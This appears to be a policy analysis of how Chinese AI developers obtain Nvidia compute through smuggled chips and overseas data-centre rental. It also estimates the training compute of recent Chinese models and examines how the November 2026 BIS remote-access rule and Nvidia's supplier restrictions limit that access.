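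If each update uses 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens, at four bytes a token, the text totals 400 megabytes. The 100-gigabit link carries that in a fraction of a second. The new weights are far bigger, 2 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model, but they travel in only one direction, and a site that gets them late can keep using the previous version. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly use attempts generated by a model two to five updates old.

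The largest decentralised example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate the model's attempts at training problems, and those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. In a run with that split, four-fifths of the compute could come from scattered chips. However, Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, which suggests that a single cluster is still more convenient for a developer that has one.

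### Smuggled chips with many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training across its own dispersed clusters from a community pooling its machines over the internet. Training on smuggled chips in China looks more like the second arrangement.

Many owners have too few chips to take part in a DiLoCo run, because every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. For a trillion parameters, the weights and optimiser state alone take about 12 terabytes at 32 bits, which fills the memory of 150 H100s. A university with a few servers could join only if the owners divided the model itself among their sites. The company Pluralis Research did this for Pluralis-8B, and *Agora* (2026) reports that the run was 63 percent as efficient as a central H100 cluster.

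An owner with 300 H100s could hold a copy of the model. Finishing a run of Grok 4's size in nine months takes 62,000 H100s on one site, the combined total of 207 such owners. With Epoch AI's penalty for extra sites, the run would need about 750 owners with a total of 226,000 H100s. That is a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the smuggled computing power in China.

Those owners would have to give up their chips for nine months. At the August 2026 price of $2.80 an hour for an H100, paying them would cost about $4 billion, roughly four times the cost of the same run on rented chips in one place. Prices inside China may well be higher.

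They would also have to trust one another, since a faulty or dishonest participant can damage the shared model. Covenant-72B used a validator to test a sample of the contributions, reject those that did not improve the model, and pay for the rest through a blockchain. On average, about 24 contributors were active and the validator accepted contributions from about 17. This is evidence that strangers can cooperate for money at a small scale, but much weaker evidence that 750 companies could, when many of them would rather not reveal that they own restricted chips.

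The Chinese government could perhaps order the owners to cooperate. If it could do that, it could also order them to hand over the servers and then put them all in one building. Smugglers have already moved these servers across several borders, so they can be moved again. Moving them would avoid the penalty and most of the engineering involved in splitting the run. Splitting makes sense when the chips cannot be moved.

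### Rented sites in several countries

Rented sites are closer to the single-company case, because one tenant controls several large clusters and each already has a fast network inside it. Tencent is the clearest example. If Oracle has split Tencent's 100,000 chips evenly among four data centres, a run of Grok 4's size would take 22 months at one of them. Using all four would take about seven months, assuming a penalty of 1.3 for splitting the run, and that is within the practical limit.

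Tencent would need links of perhaps 100 gigabits a second between the sites, which Oracle could arrange as the provider at all of them. The November 2026 rule's treatment of linked data centres is a separate, legal obstacle. The technical risk is that Tencent would be training a model perhaps ten times as large as Covenant-72B, using the method at about 250 times the scale of that model's network. If it went wrong, Tencent could lose months of work on its best chips, so a cautious developer would first try it on a smaller run.

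ByteDance would gain less from combining sites. Adding the 90,000 H100-equivalents planned with Aolani to the 280,000 it may be using at Nusajaya would raise the effective total to about 320,000, after the penalty for training across two sites. That would cut a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run from 20 months to about 17. Adding Nscale's 2,000 B200s in Norway would not be worth the trouble.

Completing a run of that size within nine months would take about 930,000 H100-equivalents across eight sites, close to ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba would have to pool their clusters and share the resulting model, but they are competitors, and each needs its rented chips for its own products.

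## What the chips are used for and what models result

The largest Chinese companies reportedly train their models on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly run the finished models at home on Chinese chips. This suggests that smuggled and rented chips add significantly to China's ability to train large models, even though inference probably takes far more computing power in China than training does.

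### Training abroad, inference at home

The main evidence is a Financial Times report of November 2025, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The timing is a little odd because the H20 is weak for pretraining, and it suggests that Chinese companies had been using H20s for some training anyway. Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips for inference.

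A late-2026 Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), likewise calls overseas rental a "crucial workaround" for developers who want to train cutting-edge models. Moonshot depends on it more than most. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of the company's operations who said that it rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. If the schedule depends mainly on computing power, this implies that at least half of Moonshot's computing power comes from abroad. The account comes from one unnamed person, and a company facing a new restriction has reason to stress the harm.

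Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

DeepSeek is an exception. The Financial Times' sources said it trained in China and had built up a sizeable Nvidia cluster before the bans took effect. That stockpile cannot explain its April 2026 model, V4, because the traces in V4's weights match Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began selling around the end of 2024, two years after the first ban.

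Using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference also makes technical sense. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) compared Nvidia's GB300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | About 5 |
| Inference, as delivered | 2.9–3.3 |
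| Frontier training, as delivered | 8–10 |

Huawei's Ascend chips do relatively well at inference because memory speed often limits it. Training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster, and Huawei is further behind in both. For example, if a company with 1,000 Nvidia GB300s and 9,000 Ascends trains on the GB300s and runs its models on the Ascends, it gets the equivalent of 1,000 GB300s for training and about 3,000 for inference. If it swaps them, it gets the same amount of training but only a third of the inference.

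These ratios come from a newsletter's own model, and the training ratio depends on assumptions about failures and utilisation. But the companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. Blablová and Rahman (2025) note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Chinese authorities urged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to its offices, but no training run on them succeeded, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used the Huawei chips for inference.

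### Where the chips do run finished models

Some rented chips serve users. The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies also use Southeast Asian data centres for their overseas customers. ByteDance planned a cluster with Aolani for research and development outside China and to meet growing global demand, according to Realtid's *Nu får Kina tillgång till Nvidias toppteknik*, a Swedish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Moonshot wanted its European Blackwell chips for inference.

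Moonshot is short of computing power for running its models. After it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained and the company admitted on X that the model was slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued at the time that chip restrictions had hurt Chinese developers most in running their models. A year later, Moonshot had to pause new Kimi subscriptions for lack of computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

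There is much less evidence on the use of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk writes that China's training clusters need its best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, but this seems to be a judgement about where scarce chips are most useful, not an observation of where they are used. DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell cluster is the best-supported example of smuggled chips being used for training. The many small buyers have enough chips to run or fine-tune an open model but far too few to pretrain a large one.

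Chinese data rules give companies another reason to want good chips in China. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for Chinese clients inside China. A few servers are enough for that work. Small batches of smuggled chips are therefore probably used mostly for inference and fine-tuning, while the few batches of several thousand chips are more likely to be used for training.

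Chinese companies have also looked for training chips among products that Washington controls less tightly. Liu reported in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (December 2026) that ByteDance and others had recently found they could train models on large numbers of linked Nvidia desktop chips. The slow links between these chips matter less for smaller models and reinforcement learning than for a large pretraining run. The companies would have had little reason to try this if they mainly lacked inference chips.

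### Demand by workload

ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand separates training from inference. The next table restates each as the number of H100-equivalents that would have to run around the clock.

| Workload | H100e running continuously |
|---|---|
| Companies' use of models through paid interfaces | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | 45,000 |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 |
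| Casual chatbot users, about 300 million people | 1,000 |
| Other inference | 111,000 |
| All inference | 237,000 |
| Training, averaged over the year | 34,000 |

On these figures, training is about an eighth of the total. ChinaTalk has the least confidence in its surveillance and military estimate. It based its largest estimate, for paid use by companies, on OpenAI's published customer figures and a guess that Chinese demand is about 40 percent of American demand.

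Companies need more chips than the table shows because demand rises and falls. ChinaTalk assumes that inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so inference requires 431,000 installed H100e. Training clusters run for about four months a year, at 80 percent utilisation while they run, so the 298 million H100-hours of yearly training require about 128,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's training figure looks too low for 2026. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 400 million H100-hours, so if ChinaTalk is right, all Chinese developers together used less computing for training in a year than xAI used for that one run. ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million H800-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, raised that by half because it thinks Chinese laboratories understate their computing, and then scaled the result up to cover about twenty developers. But V3 dates from late 2024, and later Chinese models took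 several times as much computing.

ChinaTalk separately counts about 1.5 million H100e of rented and smuggled chips. The estimated training pool of 128,000 H100e is less than a tenth of that. Even a pool five times as large, made up only of smuggled and rented chips, would use less than half of them. The rest must be running experiments, serving users, waiting for the next training run or not yet installed.

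Most of the chip-hours on smuggled and rented chips may well go to work other than large training runs. The chips still matter a great deal for training, because the runs Chinese developers are known to have done need only a small part of the stock.

### How much compute the models took

Few developers publish their training compute, and the habit is not particularly Chinese. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, scores them out of 24 on what they disclose about pretraining, and Meta's well-documented Llama 3.1 gets 8. But developers often publish enough to estimate the compute:

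pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Most recent Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a small part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them per token. If it used them all, pretraining would take 27 times as much compute.

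The table applies the formula to five models. The inputs for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for V4 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The inputs for K3 and for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, come from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. The H100 column again assumes 35 percent utilisation.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Confidence |
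|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | Good; developer published both inputs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 930 | Good; same |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 | Good; same |
| LongCat 2.0, June 2026 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | Fair; active parameters vary by token |
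| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion, assumed | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 8,100 | Low; corpus unknown |

The formula leaves out some of the computation, including parts of the attention mechanism, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. It also covers only pretraining.

Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. At 2.5 H100e each, that many chips would need 52 to 65 days to perform the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for V4-Pro, which is close to the Unemployment Labs timeframe. The agreement is weaker evidence if Unemployment Labs worked from the same published sizes.

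The K3 estimate is the least certain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, and Nvidia's page for the model also lists the training data size as undisclosed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the formula gives. K3 would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K2's 15.5 trillion tokens and 4.4 × 10²⁵ with 70 trillion. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, would have roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' sources. If it activates the same share of them as K3 and trains on 35 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the K3 estimate.

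The evidence on hardware and location is better for some developers than for others.

| Model | Reported training hardware | Place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Nvidia Blackwells; Huawei Ascends for an unspecified part | China | Traces in the weights; unnamed sources for the place |
| Alibaba's Qwen, 2025 | High-end Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia | Two unnamed people |
| ByteDance's Doubao, 2025 | High-end Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia | The same two people |
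| Kimi K2 | Nvidia H800s | Not stated | Account of Moonshot's training |
| Kimi K3 | Nvidia GB300s, allegedly | Probably mostly abroad | White House accusation; unnamed person |
| Zhipu's GLM | Nvidia and domestic chips | Probably partly abroad | Triolo; unnamed person |
| LongCat 2.0 | Over 50,000 domestic accelerators | Not stated | Meituan's statement |

The K2 entry comes from InfoQ (2025). It fits the size of the model, since 1,100 H100s' worth of work would have occupied a cluster like DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s for about seven weeks. H800s were once legal to buy in China, so K2 did not need smuggled chips or offshore rental.

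If Meituan's account is right, it trained LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia chips. Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than an H800, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something comparable. At 30 percent utilisation, with allowance for failures, 50,000 of them would have finished the run in about 33 days. The account is consistent, but nobody outside Meituan can verify it. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Training it without Nvidia chips would be unusual, since Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

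### The largest Chinese run and the largest elsewhere

K3 has the largest compute estimate in the table. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, still the largest known training run, is about 21 times as high. The K3 figure excludes reinforcement learning, but even if Moonshot used as much compute for that as for pretraining, Grok 4 would have used about ten times as much in total. K3's pretraining would be about 1/200 the size of a hypothetical American run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026.

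K3 appears closer in scale to other leading American models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took an estimated three times as much compute to train as K3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one and a half times as much. Both came out more than a year before K3, though, and their successors' compute is unknown.

There may be a larger Chinese training run. If ByteDance controls the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, it could do K3's pretraining there in about three days and a run of Grok 4's size in two months. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a run unless ByteDance wanted them to.

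Moonshot would have needed much less. The 8,000 Blackwells it later tried to rent in Europe could have pretrained K3 in about 40 days. At the August 2026 price of $2.80 per H100-hour, renting chips for the run would have cost about $54 million. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses for a model, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs were also the smaller part at MiniMax and Zhipu. If K3's final run was a fifth of the total, the model took at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 11,000 H100s running for a year.

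### The capability gap

Chinese developers are not far behind American ones in model capability. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, cites another Epoch AI comparison that puts Chinese models about seven months behind leading American ones. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates its own lag at three to six months.

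Kimi K3 made the gap between Chinese and US models look smaller still. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

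Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and K3's result on a broader measure is less dramatic. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index is exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. It also judges that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

None of these lags measures compute. GPT-4 used about as much compute as K3 and came out 40 months earlier. K3 was therefore more than three years behind the frontier in compute but, for several reasons, perhaps half a year behind in ability.

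Better methods explain a large part of K3's advantage over GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 39 in 40 months. American developers benefit from better methods too, so this alone does not explain why K3 came so close to models of its time. Chinese developers may be better at saving compute because they have had to be. Epoch AI describes efficiency as how laboratories with little compute keep up, and Moonshot credits changes in K3's architecture for its gains.

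Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from another developer's compute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation.

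Distillation probably affects post-training much more than pretraining. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would total a trillion tokens, only 3 percent of a 35-trillion-token corpus. That would still be an enormous amount of worked examples of how a strong model writes code or solves problems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws the same distinction in VOA. He expects anti-distillation measures to slow intermediate releases soon, and limits on remote computing to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The two effects can also overlap. According to one of Reuters' sources, safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delaying GLM-5.5.

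Post-training can substantially improve a model's results without new pretraining. In July 2026 DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size as the April version. According to DeepSeek, it substantially outperformed the preview of V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks, although V4-Pro had used about four times as much pretraining compute. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes Flash's lower scores on knowledge tests to its smaller size, and V4-Pro itself trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. A lag measured on coding tasks will therefore understate a shortage of pretraining compute more than a lag measured on factual knowledge.

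Release dates also affect the measured lag. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If the American frontier advances steadily, a developer on that schedule is six months further behind just before a release than just after it, a difference as large as most estimates of the gap. An American developer that holds back a finished model also shortens the measured lag, though neither side's compute has changed.

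### What the laboratories say about their shortage

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November 2026 restrictions on overseas computing, "It sets everyone back in China." The person with knowledge of Moonshot said computing power available in China could not replace the lost overseas capacity, and expected Kimi K4 to slip to around the middle of 2027. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, called the combination of chip limits and anti-distillation measures a "total lockdown" in the short term.

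These statements also serve the speakers' interests. A laboratory that says it has few chips can make its models look more impressive, explain a late release to investors and draw less attention to any chips it should not have. ChinaTalk sees the same incentive to understate published training figures, so it raised V3's by half. Complaints from Chinese companies may also help those in Washington who argue that the controls work, but it is hard to see what the companies gain from that.

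Chinese companies also have a reason to claim independence from Nvidia, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Neither claim shows how much of the pretraining runs on domestic hardware. The announcements about V4 were similarly vague. Huawei did not specify which stage of training had used its Ascend chips, and a fleet of 16,000 of them, the number DeepSeek's founder reportedly gave investors, could have handled much of the post-training and inference even if none were used for pretraining.

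Companies' spending and lost business are better evidence of a shortage than their public statements. Moonshot turned away paying subscribers when it ran short of computing power, losing revenue it would be unlikely to give up just to support a claim of scarcity. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one of Reuters' sources. With its flagship GLM-5.5 behind schedule, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. The shortage is probably real, but companies' public statements are a poor guide to its size.

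## How the November 2026 rule and supplier checks limit access

Tencent and Moonshot were reacting to a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese tenants a few weeks earlier, and some of its sellers have since gone further than the rule requires. These measures make it hard for a Chinese company to rent newly delivered chips abroad, but so far they have had much less effect on chips already installed there.

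### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. Its main provision, on rental, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, Hong Kong or Macau, so ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary counts. The rule treats companies from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran, the same way.

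WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering all the access that such companies have at a site, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed it. The threshold also covers "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one tenant's chips among several connected buildings, and Tencent's chips in several Oracle data centres probably count together if a network joins them.

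According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also requires a supplier to get a licence if a non-Chinese tenant trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

There is one exemption, for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos or products for users. The chips must be used for nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations, has the most to gain, but it would have trouble using the exemption for a whole campus. ChinaTalk estimated that recommendation systems in China need about 30,000 H100e running continuously, and even a much larger allowance for TikTok's users abroad would fall well short of the 280,000 H100e at Nusajaya.

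A separate provision on smuggling now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 allegedly had to convince only a server maker that it would use the servers itself. A similar buyer in Malaysia would now have to convince BIS as well.

Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved companies. The other law firms name only the five countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which probably explains the difference.

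Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to a separate article in National Law Review (2026), these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination.

### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12 million threshold with its 758th H100, or 95 servers. At 35 percent utilisation, those chips could do about a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute in 90 days:

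758 × 2.7 × 10²¹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The next table shows how long the same 758 chips would need for the runs discussed so far.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 years |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 years |

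A Chinese company can still rent enough chips without a licence to pretrain a model like Kimi K2, but not one like K3 within the practical limit of about nine months. All the rented clusters of known size exceed the licence threshold. The unnamed developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia would have used about three times the threshold if its 2,400 chips were H100s. Nscale's lease to ByteDance in Norway is about six times the threshold, and the Nusajaya campus is about 370 times.

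The threshold is stricter for B300s than for B200s because TPP overstates the B300's usefulness for training. National Law Review calculates that a site reaches the threshold with 334 B200s or 223 B300s. For training, these are equivalent to about 835 and 560 H100s.

WilmerHale calls the threshold low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed orders more than twice that size without a licence. But that allowance applied to each buyer's total purchases in a year, while the new threshold applies only to the computing power that companies from the restricted countries use.

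### Chips already installed abroad

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

That threat is much stronger for some providers than for others. Oracle needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips for OpenAI and its other customers, so it can hardly risk losing them to keep ByteDance as a tenant. A small neocloud with one finished building and a five-year lease to a Chinese tenant has less to lose, although it would struggle to replace broken chips.

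The legal basis for the deadline is also unclear. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips, which needs a licence, but a data centre that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2025 has not changed its use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

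BIS now claims that renting more than half of a site to a Chinese company has broken the rules since 2023, and it urges companies that have done so to report themselves. An operator of such a site would have to describe the arrangement in its licence application, which would give BIS evidence of what the agency considers a past violation.

The 90 days also leave enough time for a large training run. If ByteDance controls the Nusajaya campus, it could complete a run of Grok 4's size there in about 60 days and transfer the model to China before the deadline. A company that expected to lose its cluster in February would have good reason to start its largest run immediately.

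### Hidden tenants and split clusters

Suppliers must find out who uses the chips they sell. They must collect the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

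This makes it riskier for a supplier to avoid asking, but a tenant can still deceive it. The developer in the hard-drive case rented through a Malaysian company with an offshore parent. A careful data centre would now have to ask who owned that parent. If the tenant lied and produced plausible papers, the data centre would probably not have "knowledge" in the legal sense, which requires at least awareness of a high probability that the fact is true. The data centre also has a reason not to investigate closely, because it earns rent from the tenant.

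A Chinese company could also rent from many unconnected providers and stay under the threshold at each. For inference and small experiments, this would work almost as well as one large cluster. For pretraining, the company would have to split the run across sites and exchange results over the internet. Assuming Epoch AI's penalty for splitting a run, eight sites of 750 H100s could complete a run of K3's size in about six months. Completing a run of Grok 4's size in nine months would take about 240 such sites.

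Networking the sites for one training run might make them count as linked data centres. But each provider would see only its own 750 chips, and only the tenant would know about the rest. Eight tenancies might escape notice, but it seems very unlikely that 240 would.

### American providers and licences

The exemption for American buyers applies only to the five-country licence. WilmerHale notes that the rental provision has no exception for data centres that US companies run. Oracle can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to keep renting them to ByteDance at this scale.

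According to National Law Review's interpretation, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there are not exports. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent a cluster in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor. This is the largest remaining legal gap, although American officials can monitor such a cluster more easily and few providers would want the publicity.

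BIS can also license what the rule restricts. It will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for sending B300s to China. BIS already considers applications to sell H200s directly to Chinese buyers, so it would be odd to refuse the same companies the use of H200s in Malaysia.

US agencies may disagree on how strict to be. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual wording as a sign of a split between agencies. If BIS was reluctant to issue the rule, it may be more willing to grant exceptions to it.

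### How much BIS can check

BIS's record suggests that it will learn of many violations late. US authorities opened their Megaspeed investigation in 2024, but BIS did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges about ten months after the largest alleged shipments. Rental is harder to trace than smuggling in one respect, because it leaves no server in China with a serial number to check.

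Satellite images reveal large sites, and the monthly reports will show BIS how many chips American companies send to the five countries. Neither source shows who logs in to the chips, so BIS will depend on what the operators tell it.

Licences will add to BIS's work. It expected about 1,000 extra applications a year just from ending special privileges for three chip factories in China, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Shipments to data centres in five countries could produce at least as many. BIS has also suspended, until 10 January 2027, a rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Until then it has to list each affiliate by name, as it did with Megaspeed's, and an owner can set up a new, unlisted one.

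BIS is relying partly on foreign governments. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia checks the disclosures, they would help find missing chips, because a building that imported 10,000 B300s but uses two megawatts is not running most of them.

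### Nvidia and its sellers

In early November, before BIS acted, Nvidia told cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a share of revenue, while CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to companies renting more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. One provider complained that the requirement would "definitely hurt business".

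The limit was toughest on small providers. Nscale, which earned most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's subsidiary, would have failed the revenue test. Oracle's worldwide business is so large that the company would pass easily even with ByteDance as its largest GPU customer, unless Nvidia measured each site separately.

*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule came out, companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms. A provider that rents 50 H100s to a Shanghai start-up is far below the legal threshold but could still lose its supply. The sellers' caution makes sense because they would otherwise have to work out how much computing power each Chinese tenant uses across all linked sites, and they could be liable if they got it wrong.

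Nvidia also paused shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia was holding their orders, according to a Financial Times report that Leon summarises in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. The pause affects even buyers with no Chinese customers. It is unclear whether it covers American companies, which do not need the new licences.

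The location-tracking feature that Nvidia is developing for Blackwell chips could reveal that a server had moved from Johor to Shanghai, but it would not detect offshore rental, because the rented server does not move.

All of these measures apply to new deliveries, so a provider that already has its chips and wants no more can ignore the sellers, but it still can't ignore BIS.

### Rents, Beijing and Congress

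Rents for B300s fell by about 7 percent in the month to late November, according to Leon. Sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and Asian providers were offering their servers to American customers instead. King estimated that Chinese companies rent only about 7 percent of the capacity available worldwide, so one would expect a modest fall. Rents could fall further when existing leases end.

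The price of a B300 server inside China rose by about 7 percent between October and early December. Tenants turning to the black market may have pushed it up, but so may a shortage of servers, to which the autumn's arrests and seizures probably contributed.

Beijing has threatened countermeasures. Chinese technology companies have begun moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to domestic ones, according to the Reuters report that quoted Tencent's plans for 2027.

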